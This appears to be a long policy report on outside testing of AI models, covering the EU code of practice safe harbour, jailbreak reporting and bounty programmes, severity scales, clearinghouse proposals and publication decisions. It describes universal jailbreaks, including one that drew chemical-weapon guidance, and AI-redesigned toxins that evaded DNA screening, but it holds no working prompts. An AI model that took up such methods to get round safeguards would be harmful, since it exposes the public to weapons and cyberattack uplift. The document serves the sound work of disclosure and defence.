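Before release, signatories must test the model themselves and have qualified independent external evaluators test it too. They are excused from external testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial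 secrets they will see. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission.

Once the model is on the market, signatories promise to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable version. The evaluators also get the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception applies for similarly safe models. Signatories must publish their criteria for judging applications, so a university can see what it has to meet. Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train models on the tests without permission.

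The code defines "independent external" as a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An individual without an employer can therefore qualify, but a university laboratory that relies on grants from the signatory might not. The definition doesn't specify how much money amounts to dependence.

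Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results, which covers both legal and technical safe harbour. To keep the protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission, misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law or use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. They also may not use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the signatory's public disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

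These are better terms than most academics have, but they probably protect few people. The promise refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the company has admitted. A student who tests the public chatbot through her own subscription would struggle to rely on it. The code also doesn't define "adequate", so a company could admit three evaluators and claim to have met its commitment. The clause gives no right of appeal to an evaluator who loses her account. She could complain to the European AI Office, which assesses compliance, but her project might be over before the office acted.

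The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms whose models are unlikely to count as systemic risks. If they don't, the safety and security chapter doesn't require those firms to provide anything to outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

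### If a criminal claims to be a researcher

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would use it. A doctoral student and a criminal trying to get a model to write malware may enter the same prompts, and the criminal will claim to be a researcher if that keeps his account open.

The objection has a good answer in the case of lawsuits, because a legal safe harbour depends on what the person did, and a court can examine that afterwards. Someone who sold the malware instead of reporting the flaw would get no protection. Longpre and colleagues also argue that the present rules mainly discourage honest people from looking for flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

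This answer is weaker for account suspensions, because they are meant to stop harm before it happens. If a developer investigates for a month before suspending the thief's account, the thief may have his malware by the end of the first day. Under a technical safe harbour, developers therefore have to identify genuine researchers in advance or reverse mistaken suspensions quickly.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities or other trusted bodies decide who gets protected accounts. Each body would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. A university knows its own staff much better than a developer does. But the developer would still choose which bodies to trust and could leave out its critics. Universities would need someone to do the vetting, since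 their ethics committees seldom review jailbreak studies. A university that is responsible for misuse may also turn down risky projects that are worth doing, and a criminal could steal a key from a careless laboratory.

Another suggestion is *pre-registration*. Before a study begins, the researchers would give the developer their names, affiliations, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics they intend to test. If the developer's monitoring flagged the account, staff could check whether its activity matched the plan. The intrusion team could easily register its study because it already knows what its volunteers will attempt. Exploratory red teaming is harder to register because a tester who finds an unexpected weakness will want to follow it. Registration could also let an unscrupulous company fix the particular fault that the researchers were about to measure and leave similar ones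 in place. The plan should therefore go to an independent body that reveals only what is needed to check a flagged account.

Researchers who lose their accounts anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The developer could also ask the head of the researcher's department whether the university supports the work, which would expose most impostors. Many evaluations last less than 30 days, however, and the intrusion team might lose its volunteers while it waited. The reviewer could order temporary access to a restricted account during the appeal, with the most dangerous topics blocked. The reviewer would need funding, and researchers might doubt the decisions if the developer provided it.

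All these arrangements favour people affiliated with institutions. Under the pre-registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketch, the developer would ask whether a flagged account belonged to a recognised research institution. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, might have failed that test. Longpre and colleagues would also recognise some non-profit research groups, such as EleutherAI. These groups could perhaps sponsor outsiders, but a newcomer would still have to persuade one of them to take responsibility for her.

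An independent body could instead vouch for people based on their record, such as flaws they have reported responsibly. A beginner has no record, so she could start with an account protected only for harmless test requests and earn wider protection later. She would still have to prove her identity, which might deter someone who needs to stay anonymous because she is testing her own employer's product.

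## Reporting jailbreaks and other flaws to developers

A researcher who finds a jailbreak without losing her account still has to report it to someone who can fix it. Software security has had a routine for reporting flaws for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from it.

### How coordinated disclosure works in software

An engineer might find a flaw in code that several companies use in their products. She would report it privately to the company whose product she was testing and explain how to reproduce it. The company's staff would then *triage* the report, meaning they would check whether the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and decide how soon to deal with it. They can rate its severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which much of the industry uses.

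The other companies need to know too. If the engineer can't identify them all, she can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). CERT/CC takes in reports, contacts the affected companies and helps arrange an *embargo*, a period in which the companies work on a fix and nobody publishes the flaw.

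Once the companies have released their fixes, CERT/CC publishes an advisory about the flaw, and the engineer can take public credit for finding it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC can also give the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that suppliers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

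Embargoes delay the publication of a flaw only briefly, so companies have a reason to fix it quickly and cannot keep it secret indefinitely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, for example, covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic aims to share the details after 30 days if a flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out.

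### Why jailbreaks fit this routine badly

Suppose the doctoral student's jailbreak program has produced a method that works on four of her six models. She has four developers to notify, and also every business that has built a product on one of those models. She may not know who those businesses are.

Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this problem at an online workshop on outside testing of AI, held on 28 October 2024 by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. He had started his career as a penetration tester, breaking into computer systems with their owners' permission, and had followed set rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. With AI models, he mostly wrote a paper and posted it online, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). If a flaw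 was in a developer's API, he did not know whether to tell only the developer or also the companies that used the API.

A fix for a jailbreak is also less definite than a fix for a software bug. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. An embargo that ends "when the flaw is fixed" therefore needs a definition of "fixed", such as a jailbreak success rate below an agreed figure.

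The US government and Anthropic judged the severity of the same report very differently. The government considered it serious enough to restrict exports of the model, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic responded that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. The two sides had no common scale for settling the disagreement, and both could have been reasonable, because the government was reacting to a failed safeguard and Anthropic was measuring how much an attacker would gain.

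Evidence of a flaw can be dangerous. A student who wants to prove that a jailbreak yields instructions for making a weapon may have to send the instructions, and a relevant expert must read them to check whether they are correct. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *FLARE-AI* that if a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. They examined twelve reporting systems and found that few gave any guidance on this.

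Speakers at the 2024 workshop disagreed about how much these problems require new procedures. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon said that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence considered AI harder to test than software, because a model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next and the cause of a failure is difficult to find.

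McIlvenny's estimate covers whole AI systems, including the ordinary software around the model, and the existing routine should work well for that software. A jailbreak more likely belongs to the other half, because a model's failure to refuse usually isn't a programming mistake that a careful engineer could have avoided.

### The 2025 proposal for flaw reports and a disclosure centre

The workshop led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from 24 organisations. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarised it for a wider audience in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected developers, because they lack legal protection and don't know where to send a report.

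The paper uses "flaw" to mean safety problems as well as security faults, and proposes a standard form for reporting both. The form records which system the researcher tested and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies the behaviour violates. It also has tags to help the recipient decide what to deal with first.

If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the researcher should report how often it appears, in addition to the details normally given for a software flaw. If the developer knows that a prompt produced a harmful answer in 30 of 1,000 attempts, it can repeat the test after a fix and see whether the rate has fallen. The developer can't make that comparison from a single screenshot, and may be unable to reproduce the answer it shows.

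Developers would publish *rules of engagement*, the conditions that outside testers must follow, and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them, which would put the burden of proof on the company. They would also offer bounties for a wide range of flaws and provide an interface through which researchers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company worked on a fix. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow this.

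The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI much of what CERT/CC does for software. It would receive reports of flaws and pass them to whoever could help, including suppliers of training data, model developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo before public disclosure and handle requests to extend it.

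The authors include staff of Google and Microsoft, so the proposal has some support inside the industry, though that doesn't commit either company to adopting it. They also include staff of HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both sell the kind of reporting programme the paper recommends. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, two of HackerOne's contributors, Cohen and Sherrets, call for "default to disclosure" in AI and cite their company's bounties as evidence that outside scrutiny works. Their experience is relevant, but they would gain if developers took the advice.

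### Where a researcher could send a jailbreak in August 2026

More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that reporting still worked poorly. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and has found several serious jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. They know the subject first-hand, but they are also complaining about how companies treated their own reports, and an organisation like FAR.AI might be a candidate to do some of the work they propose.

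Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading against criteria they could not see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher with such a jailbreak had no safe way to report it outside the bounties.

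Anthropic's own pages support most of this. The company began paying for jailbreaks in 2024, with a top reward of $15,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists a maximum of $35,000 as of March 2026. The programme accepts applications all year and gives participants free access to a model for testing. It pays for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many harmful requests, if they extract detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. This scope is narrower than the range of weapons Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Anthropic decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric.

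Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, whose NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

However, their claim that no route exists outside the bounties is too strong in Anthropic's case. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company invites anyone to email reports of jailbreaks. In the rules of its public bug bounty, updated in May 2026, it also asks for jailbreaks by email, but gives a different address. It does not ask the sender to sign an NDA in either document.

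Still, the disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope, so the student can't be sure that its safe harbour protects her or that its promise to acknowledge reports within three business days applies to her email. The public bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks, which are out of scope.

Anthropic's documents are also inconsistent on whether researchers may tell other developers about a flaw. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every affected company and says it will never try to restrict this. The confidentiality rules for its invited bounty contain no exception for such reports. A student whose method works on four companies' models would be wise to get written permission, before she signs, to tell the other three.

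Besides its bounties, OpenAI has a general form for reporting harmful content. In their survey, Longpre and colleagues found that the form offered neither public disclosure nor coordination with other organisations. It may be enough for reporting a single bad answer, but it is less suited to reporting a method that could produce thousands of them.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme for AI products but encourages researchers to report them in other ways. Google doesn't think a reward programme is the right format for such problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its explanation that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

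Google's reason is a fair argument against paying for each jailbreak as a separate bug, since one weakness can produce many variants, but it doesn't explain why researchers should have no suitable place to describe the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools inside Google's product, which were a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a form for reporting illegal content, with no promise of action. Both tools collect complaints about particular answers and have no place to explain a technique that works on many questions.

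The same two authors report that Meta also excluded jailbreaks, and that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, told researchers to email jailbreaks to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of one report, and the company may have acted without telling him. But he had no way to find out, and a less persistent researcher might conclude that reporting was a waste of time.

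### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reason to want a working jailbreak kept secret until it is fixed, because anyone who reads about it can use it. Limiting a bounty to invited participants keeps the number of reports manageable. Anthropic made a 2025 bounty round invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

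These reasons are weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think permanent secrecy protects companies' reputations more than the public. It prevents governments and customers from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly developers respond. It may also drive away good testers, some of whom publish on social media instead, where criminals can see the method before any developer has blocked it.

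But it can sometimes be justified to keep the exact prompt secret permanently, because a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's, or on the same model after small changes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This would weaken developers' security only a little, and the student could still publish a general account of her work.

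Developers also have a financial and reputational interest in how flaws are graded, since calling a jailbreak minor saves money on the bounty and avoids embarrassment. Even with contacts at many companies, Gleave's organisation finds that they listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Under their proposal, researchers could appeal to such an expert, and a developer that overruled the expert would need its leaders' approval and would have to count the decision in its published statistics.

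### Anthropic's cyber channel and its severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 led Anthropic to create a more open channel. On 30 June 2026 it announced a programme, run through HackerOne, for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. It also promised a team to watch its key reporting channels around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, it will immediately start deploying preliminary defences.

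Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms as much better than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biology bounty to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. That is plausible given the timing, though software security also has a longer tradition of open reporting than biosecurity does. Either way, a major developer has shown that it can accept reports of dangerous flaws without permanently barring researchers from discussing them.

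Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In the early draft that Anthropic published, assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- *Capability gain*: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
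- *Breadth*: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill does someone who knows the technique need to turn it into an attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. This should make it harder for a company to argue for a lower rating afterwards, although whoever assigns the four scores still has a great deal of influence.

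Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Finding Log4Shell with the same jailbreak today would not help an attacker, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, and uplift studies apply the same idea when they measure marginal risk. But the existing tools include other companies' models. If a technique works on four models, each developer could say that its own model adds little because the other three provide the same help. Assessors should therefore also score a shared jailbreak against a baseline that excludes all the affected models.

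The discoverability score may also reward leaks. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum if it is already public. These scores accurately reflect the immediate danger, but a researcher who stays quiet may get a lower rating, and perhaps a slower response, than one who posts the method online. Developers could avoid this by basing deadlines for fixes on the other three scores.

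*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a rival set of four criteria. They are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent of the second criterion, which is important for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps.

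### Sending one report to everyone affected

Developers benefit from better grading only if they receive the report. FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is software intended to get reports to them. Longpre and colleagues designed it after surveying twelve reporting systems and talking with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Eight of the twelve systems coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and three allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or passed them to competitors.

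A FLARE-AI user first states whether the flaw has caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the program doesn't accept the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it requires six pieces of information and offers up to 30 fields in all, showing only those that apply. It then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format and suggests which developers, databases and coordinators should get it. The user chooses the recipients or just downloads the file.

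CERT/CC is one possible recipient of reports from FLARE-AI. Its staff can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue a CVE number if warranted. A student with a jailbreak that works on four models would fill in one form instead of several, and would get help from people who have spent years persuading competing companies to work to the same timetable.

But FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it appeared on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The designers had tested early versions with security researchers but had not yet measured whether the system led to more reports or faster fixes. For now, the student should contact each developer herself, send CERT/CC a copy, and leave the harmful answers out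 of her first message. She can send those once someone gives her a secure way to do so.

Developers can also share reports with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement to do this, which members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They can exchange information about flaws such as jailbreaks, about threats to their models and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as to improve their safeguards.

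The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. Its claim doesn't necessarily contradict the survey's finding, because confidential sharing leaves little public evidence. The arrangement could help academics if a member that receives their report shares it with the others. However, SpaceXAI is not part of it, and researchers can't tell whether a member passed their reports on. The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks shared each year without giving attackers useful information.

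### Would an independent clearinghouse work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of these tasks. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked. Specialists in subjects such as biology would help it grade the reports on a scale built with input from all the frontier developers. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them a bounty and release statistics on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

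This idea adds grading and payment to the 2025 proposal for a disclosure centre, which would make it much more expensive. An open channel attracts poor reports as well as good ones. Anthropic already reserves the right to reject theoretical reports and false alarms generated by AI or automatic scanners in its public bounty. A clearinghouse would have to sort through similar material for every developer and have scientists on call to decide whether a model's description of a weapon was correct.

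Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties, but they leave open who would pay the staff. If developers paid for everything, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it graded. Fixed contributions, agreed several years ahead and independent of any company's results, would reduce the pressure to grade leniently. Some public money would also help, especially if a developer threatened to leave after a year of poor results.

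Legal liability is harder to deal with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid recording risks because the records could later help someone sue them for negligence. A clearinghouse would create a dated record of this kind, which gives developers a strong reason to stay out, even though the public has an equally strong reason to want them in. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share less if they fear being punished for it, and it wants clearer legal protection. A compromise would be to protect companies that fix a reported flaw by the deadline and leave those that ignore it exposed to lawsuits. The clearinghouse might also need protection, because it could be sued if a criminal carried out an attack using a jailbreak it had graded as minor.

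A collection of working jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues warn of this danger, and FLARE-AI avoids it by storing no reports centrally. But the recipients still keep copies, and a dozen company inboxes may be easier to break into than one well-guarded archive. An organisation that stores nothing also can't check whether a fix still works six months later or count how often a model has failed. The clearinghouse could store the method, the harmful answers and the identity of the model in separate systems, delete the answers after grading, and keep only what it needs for retesting.

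The clearinghouse would also need to take care with its statistics. Gleave and other researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Someone could count these as hundreds of flaws or as a few flaws in many combinations. Models that attract more testers would also accumulate more reports, so a count of reports could make a little-tested model look safer than a heavily tested one. The time a developer takes to fix a flaw is a better measure of how it behaves, provided that the clearinghouse decides what counts as a fix.

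The biggest doubt is whether developers would act on the reports. If a software company misses the deadline, the details of the flaw can be published, and its customers can at least disconnect the product or find another defence. A clearinghouse can't credibly threaten to publish a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, because that would harm the public as well as the company. It could publish only the developer's name, the severity of the flaw and the number of days since the report. This might embarrass a company that sells to banks or governments, but a company that doesn't answer emails about safety may not care.

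CNAS proposes that the US government handle these reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other models and judge their severity. They would also share information within the government and authorise public disclosure. The government would then choose a response in proportion to the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access. Officials could put far more pressure on a developer than a non-profit could, and would not depend on the developer for funding.

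Academics would lose much of their independence if an intelligence agency could decide when they could publish. A foreign researcher might also hesitate to send an American agency a method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. It would be better for an independent body to receive the reports and decide when they can be published, and to pass the most severe cases to the government if a developer missed the deadline. Developers would have to accept those deadlines in advance, by contract or by law, because a company that has just received an embarrassing report has little reason to agree to one.

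## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

After the doctoral student has reported her jailbreaks, an embargo determines when she can publish her paper, but she still has to decide how much to include. She could post everything, including the program that generates the jailbreaks, or say only that four of the six models failed. She also has many options in between, because she can release or withhold each part of the study separately.

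### What each part gives defenders and attackers

| Part of the study | What defenders and replicators gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the risk | They know there is something to fix | They know that an attack is possible |
| Aggregate results, such as success rates | They can compare models and check whether a fix has worked | They learn which model is weakest |
| Method | They can judge whether the result is sound and defend against similar attacks | Skilled attackers can rebuild the tool |
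| Prompts | They can repeat the test exactly | Anyone can copy them until the developer blocks them |
| Data, including models' answers | They can check how the researchers scored the answers | They may get the harmful information itself |
| Code | They save time and can find errors that the paper doesn't mention | They can automate the attack and produce new prompts when old ones fail |
| Weights of an altered model | They can study its internals and repeat every experiment | They get a permanent copy without safeguards |

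Announcing that a risk exists usually does little harm. Criminals already know that models can be jailbroken, so another announcement gives them no new ideas. But news that a new kind of attack works may help criminals, who can then spend months on it with less fear of wasting their time.

The parts of a study are also hard to keep separate. A good programmer can rebuild the code from a full description of the method, and AI coding tools make this faster. The models' answers may be both the study's best evidence and its most dangerous material. The student could have two experts score the answers independently, then publish the scores and how often the experts agreed, instead of the answers.

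For her paper, she could reasonably publish the success rates, the scoring rules and a general description of the method, while keeping the program and the harmful answers private. The intrusion team needs to withhold less from the human half of its study and can publish its volunteers' anonymised scores. The records of the model's attacks need more care because they may contain techniques that work on real software.

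A researcher who is unsure whether to publish something has a good reason to wait. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that she can still release it later, but can't take it back once it is public. However, waiting has a downside if defenders need the information now.

### When publication favours defenders

AI researchers began to argue seriously about withholding in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it tried a *staged release*, publishing progressively larger versions while watching for misuse. The first had 124 million weights and the last, released in November, had 1.5 billion. Two recent graduates had already trained and posted their own 1.5-billion-weight model in August.

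OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That finding doesn't show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary. But the graduates' copy showed that withholding a model's weights delays others only until they can train an equivalent. The delay is probably longer for today's leading models, which cost far more to train.

The following month, Shevlane and Dafoe posted the first version of *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines when publishing AI research helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Attackers gain from a paper only if they have the skill to use it and would not have discovered the same thing themselves. Defenders gain only if they understand the paper, an effective defence is possible, someone has the resources to develop it, and it reaches the people at risk.

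Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers may well find a flaw without help, the supplier can usually write a patch, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. Publishing a flaw therefore often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion from computer security, and that it may not hold for AI. For example, no software update can stop people from trusting a phone call in a cloned voice. Banks and families would have to change how they check who is calling, which could take years.

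The argument applies differently to open and closed models. If the student finds a jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can block it for every customer at once, though perhaps imperfectly. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the same method could therefore help protect the closed model but make the open one more dangerous. The framework includes no method for weighing these effects, and the student can't tell whether criminals already know the jailbreak.

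In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication. Researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Research leaders should consider those consequences earlier and praise staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider the consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations are sensible, but they cover who should think about harm and when, rather than which prompts a researcher should leave out.

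### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring papers to include a statement on social consequences in 2020 and later replaced it with a checklist. Under the 2025 rules, authors had to address possible harms, approval for research on people, and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" to a checklist question was not in itself grounds for rejection. Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advised the people making the decision. The conference could ask for changes and, in serious cases, refuse to publish.

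USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires more. For its 2026 conference, authors had to add an ethics appendix, in which they explained whom the research could affect and why they considered it right to do the work and publish it. They also had to add an open science appendix, in which they listed the material needed to check the paper and justified anything they would not share. The conference has a research ethics committee and can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if a university committee approved the study. The student's two appendices would conflict, because the open science policy makes releasing her jailbreak generator the default, while the ethics policy gives her a reason to keep it private.

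The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published no final version of the Linux study, expects authors who find a flaw in a deployed system to explain how they are protecting its users. It considers telling the supplier 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' duties. Its ethics committee can examine papers that raise serious concerns, and the conference can reject them.

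*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) states that major AI conferences, including NeurIPS, do not systematically assess dual-use risks or impose conditions on publication. This is mostly accurate for NeurIPS, which questions every author but gives only some papers a separate ethics review. The paper proposes a form on which authors would describe the foreseeable military uses of their work and the uses they object to. Other researchers would then consider it unethical to build on the work for the uses its authors object to. This norm might influence university laboratories, but criminals would ignore it.

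Declarations may also change little about how researchers behave. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found that 57% recognised that their work could be misused, but only 15% reported specific measures to prevent this. Of the 31 papers that recognised the danger, 48% reported no countermeasure, not even general advice to defenders. Across all the papers, 43% did not release their code and did not give security as the reason. Some of these researchers may have been cautious, and others may not have prepared their code for release. Conferences could find out by asking authors why they withheld each item.

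### How the Paraphrase Project reached print

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with David Baker of the University of Washington, tested whether AI could redesign a toxin so that the software would miss it. They sent sequences to four companies, and nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council saw the paper at a workshop that month and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it.

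The companies worked on fixes in private while Horvitz and Wittmann designed tests to check them. The improved software caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. The researchers decided how to tell everyone else only after that, having spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts what would be safe to share.

Their first submission to the journal *Science* left out too much for anyone to reproduce the work, and the journal rejected it. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, because the details scientists would need to repeat the designs would also let criminals repeat them. Both sides had a reasonable position. Without those details, readers would have had to trust the authors, some of whom worked for a company that develops AI.

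The solution was *managed access*, which means giving material only to vetted applicants, under conditions. *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* on 2 October 2025, and the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, so someone who needs only a low-risk summary doesn't receive the programs. *Science* had never used tiered access before. The arrangement also allows for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

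The case met most of the conditions under which Shevlane and Dafoe say publication favours defence. A fix was possible, and the few people who had to install it were willing to. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, lists Jacob Beal among the paper's authors. Beal's team made the screening software that one of the four companies used, so he could repair it himself. The student with a jailbreak has no collaborator who can fix the model if its developer ignores her emails.

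It was also slow and expensive. Almost two years passed between the first report and publication, and Horvitz provided an endowment for the organisation that controls access. A doctoral student could not wait that long or fund an endowment. The researchers were right not to make the proteins, but this means nobody knows how many would have been toxic, so the severity of the flaw remains an estimate.

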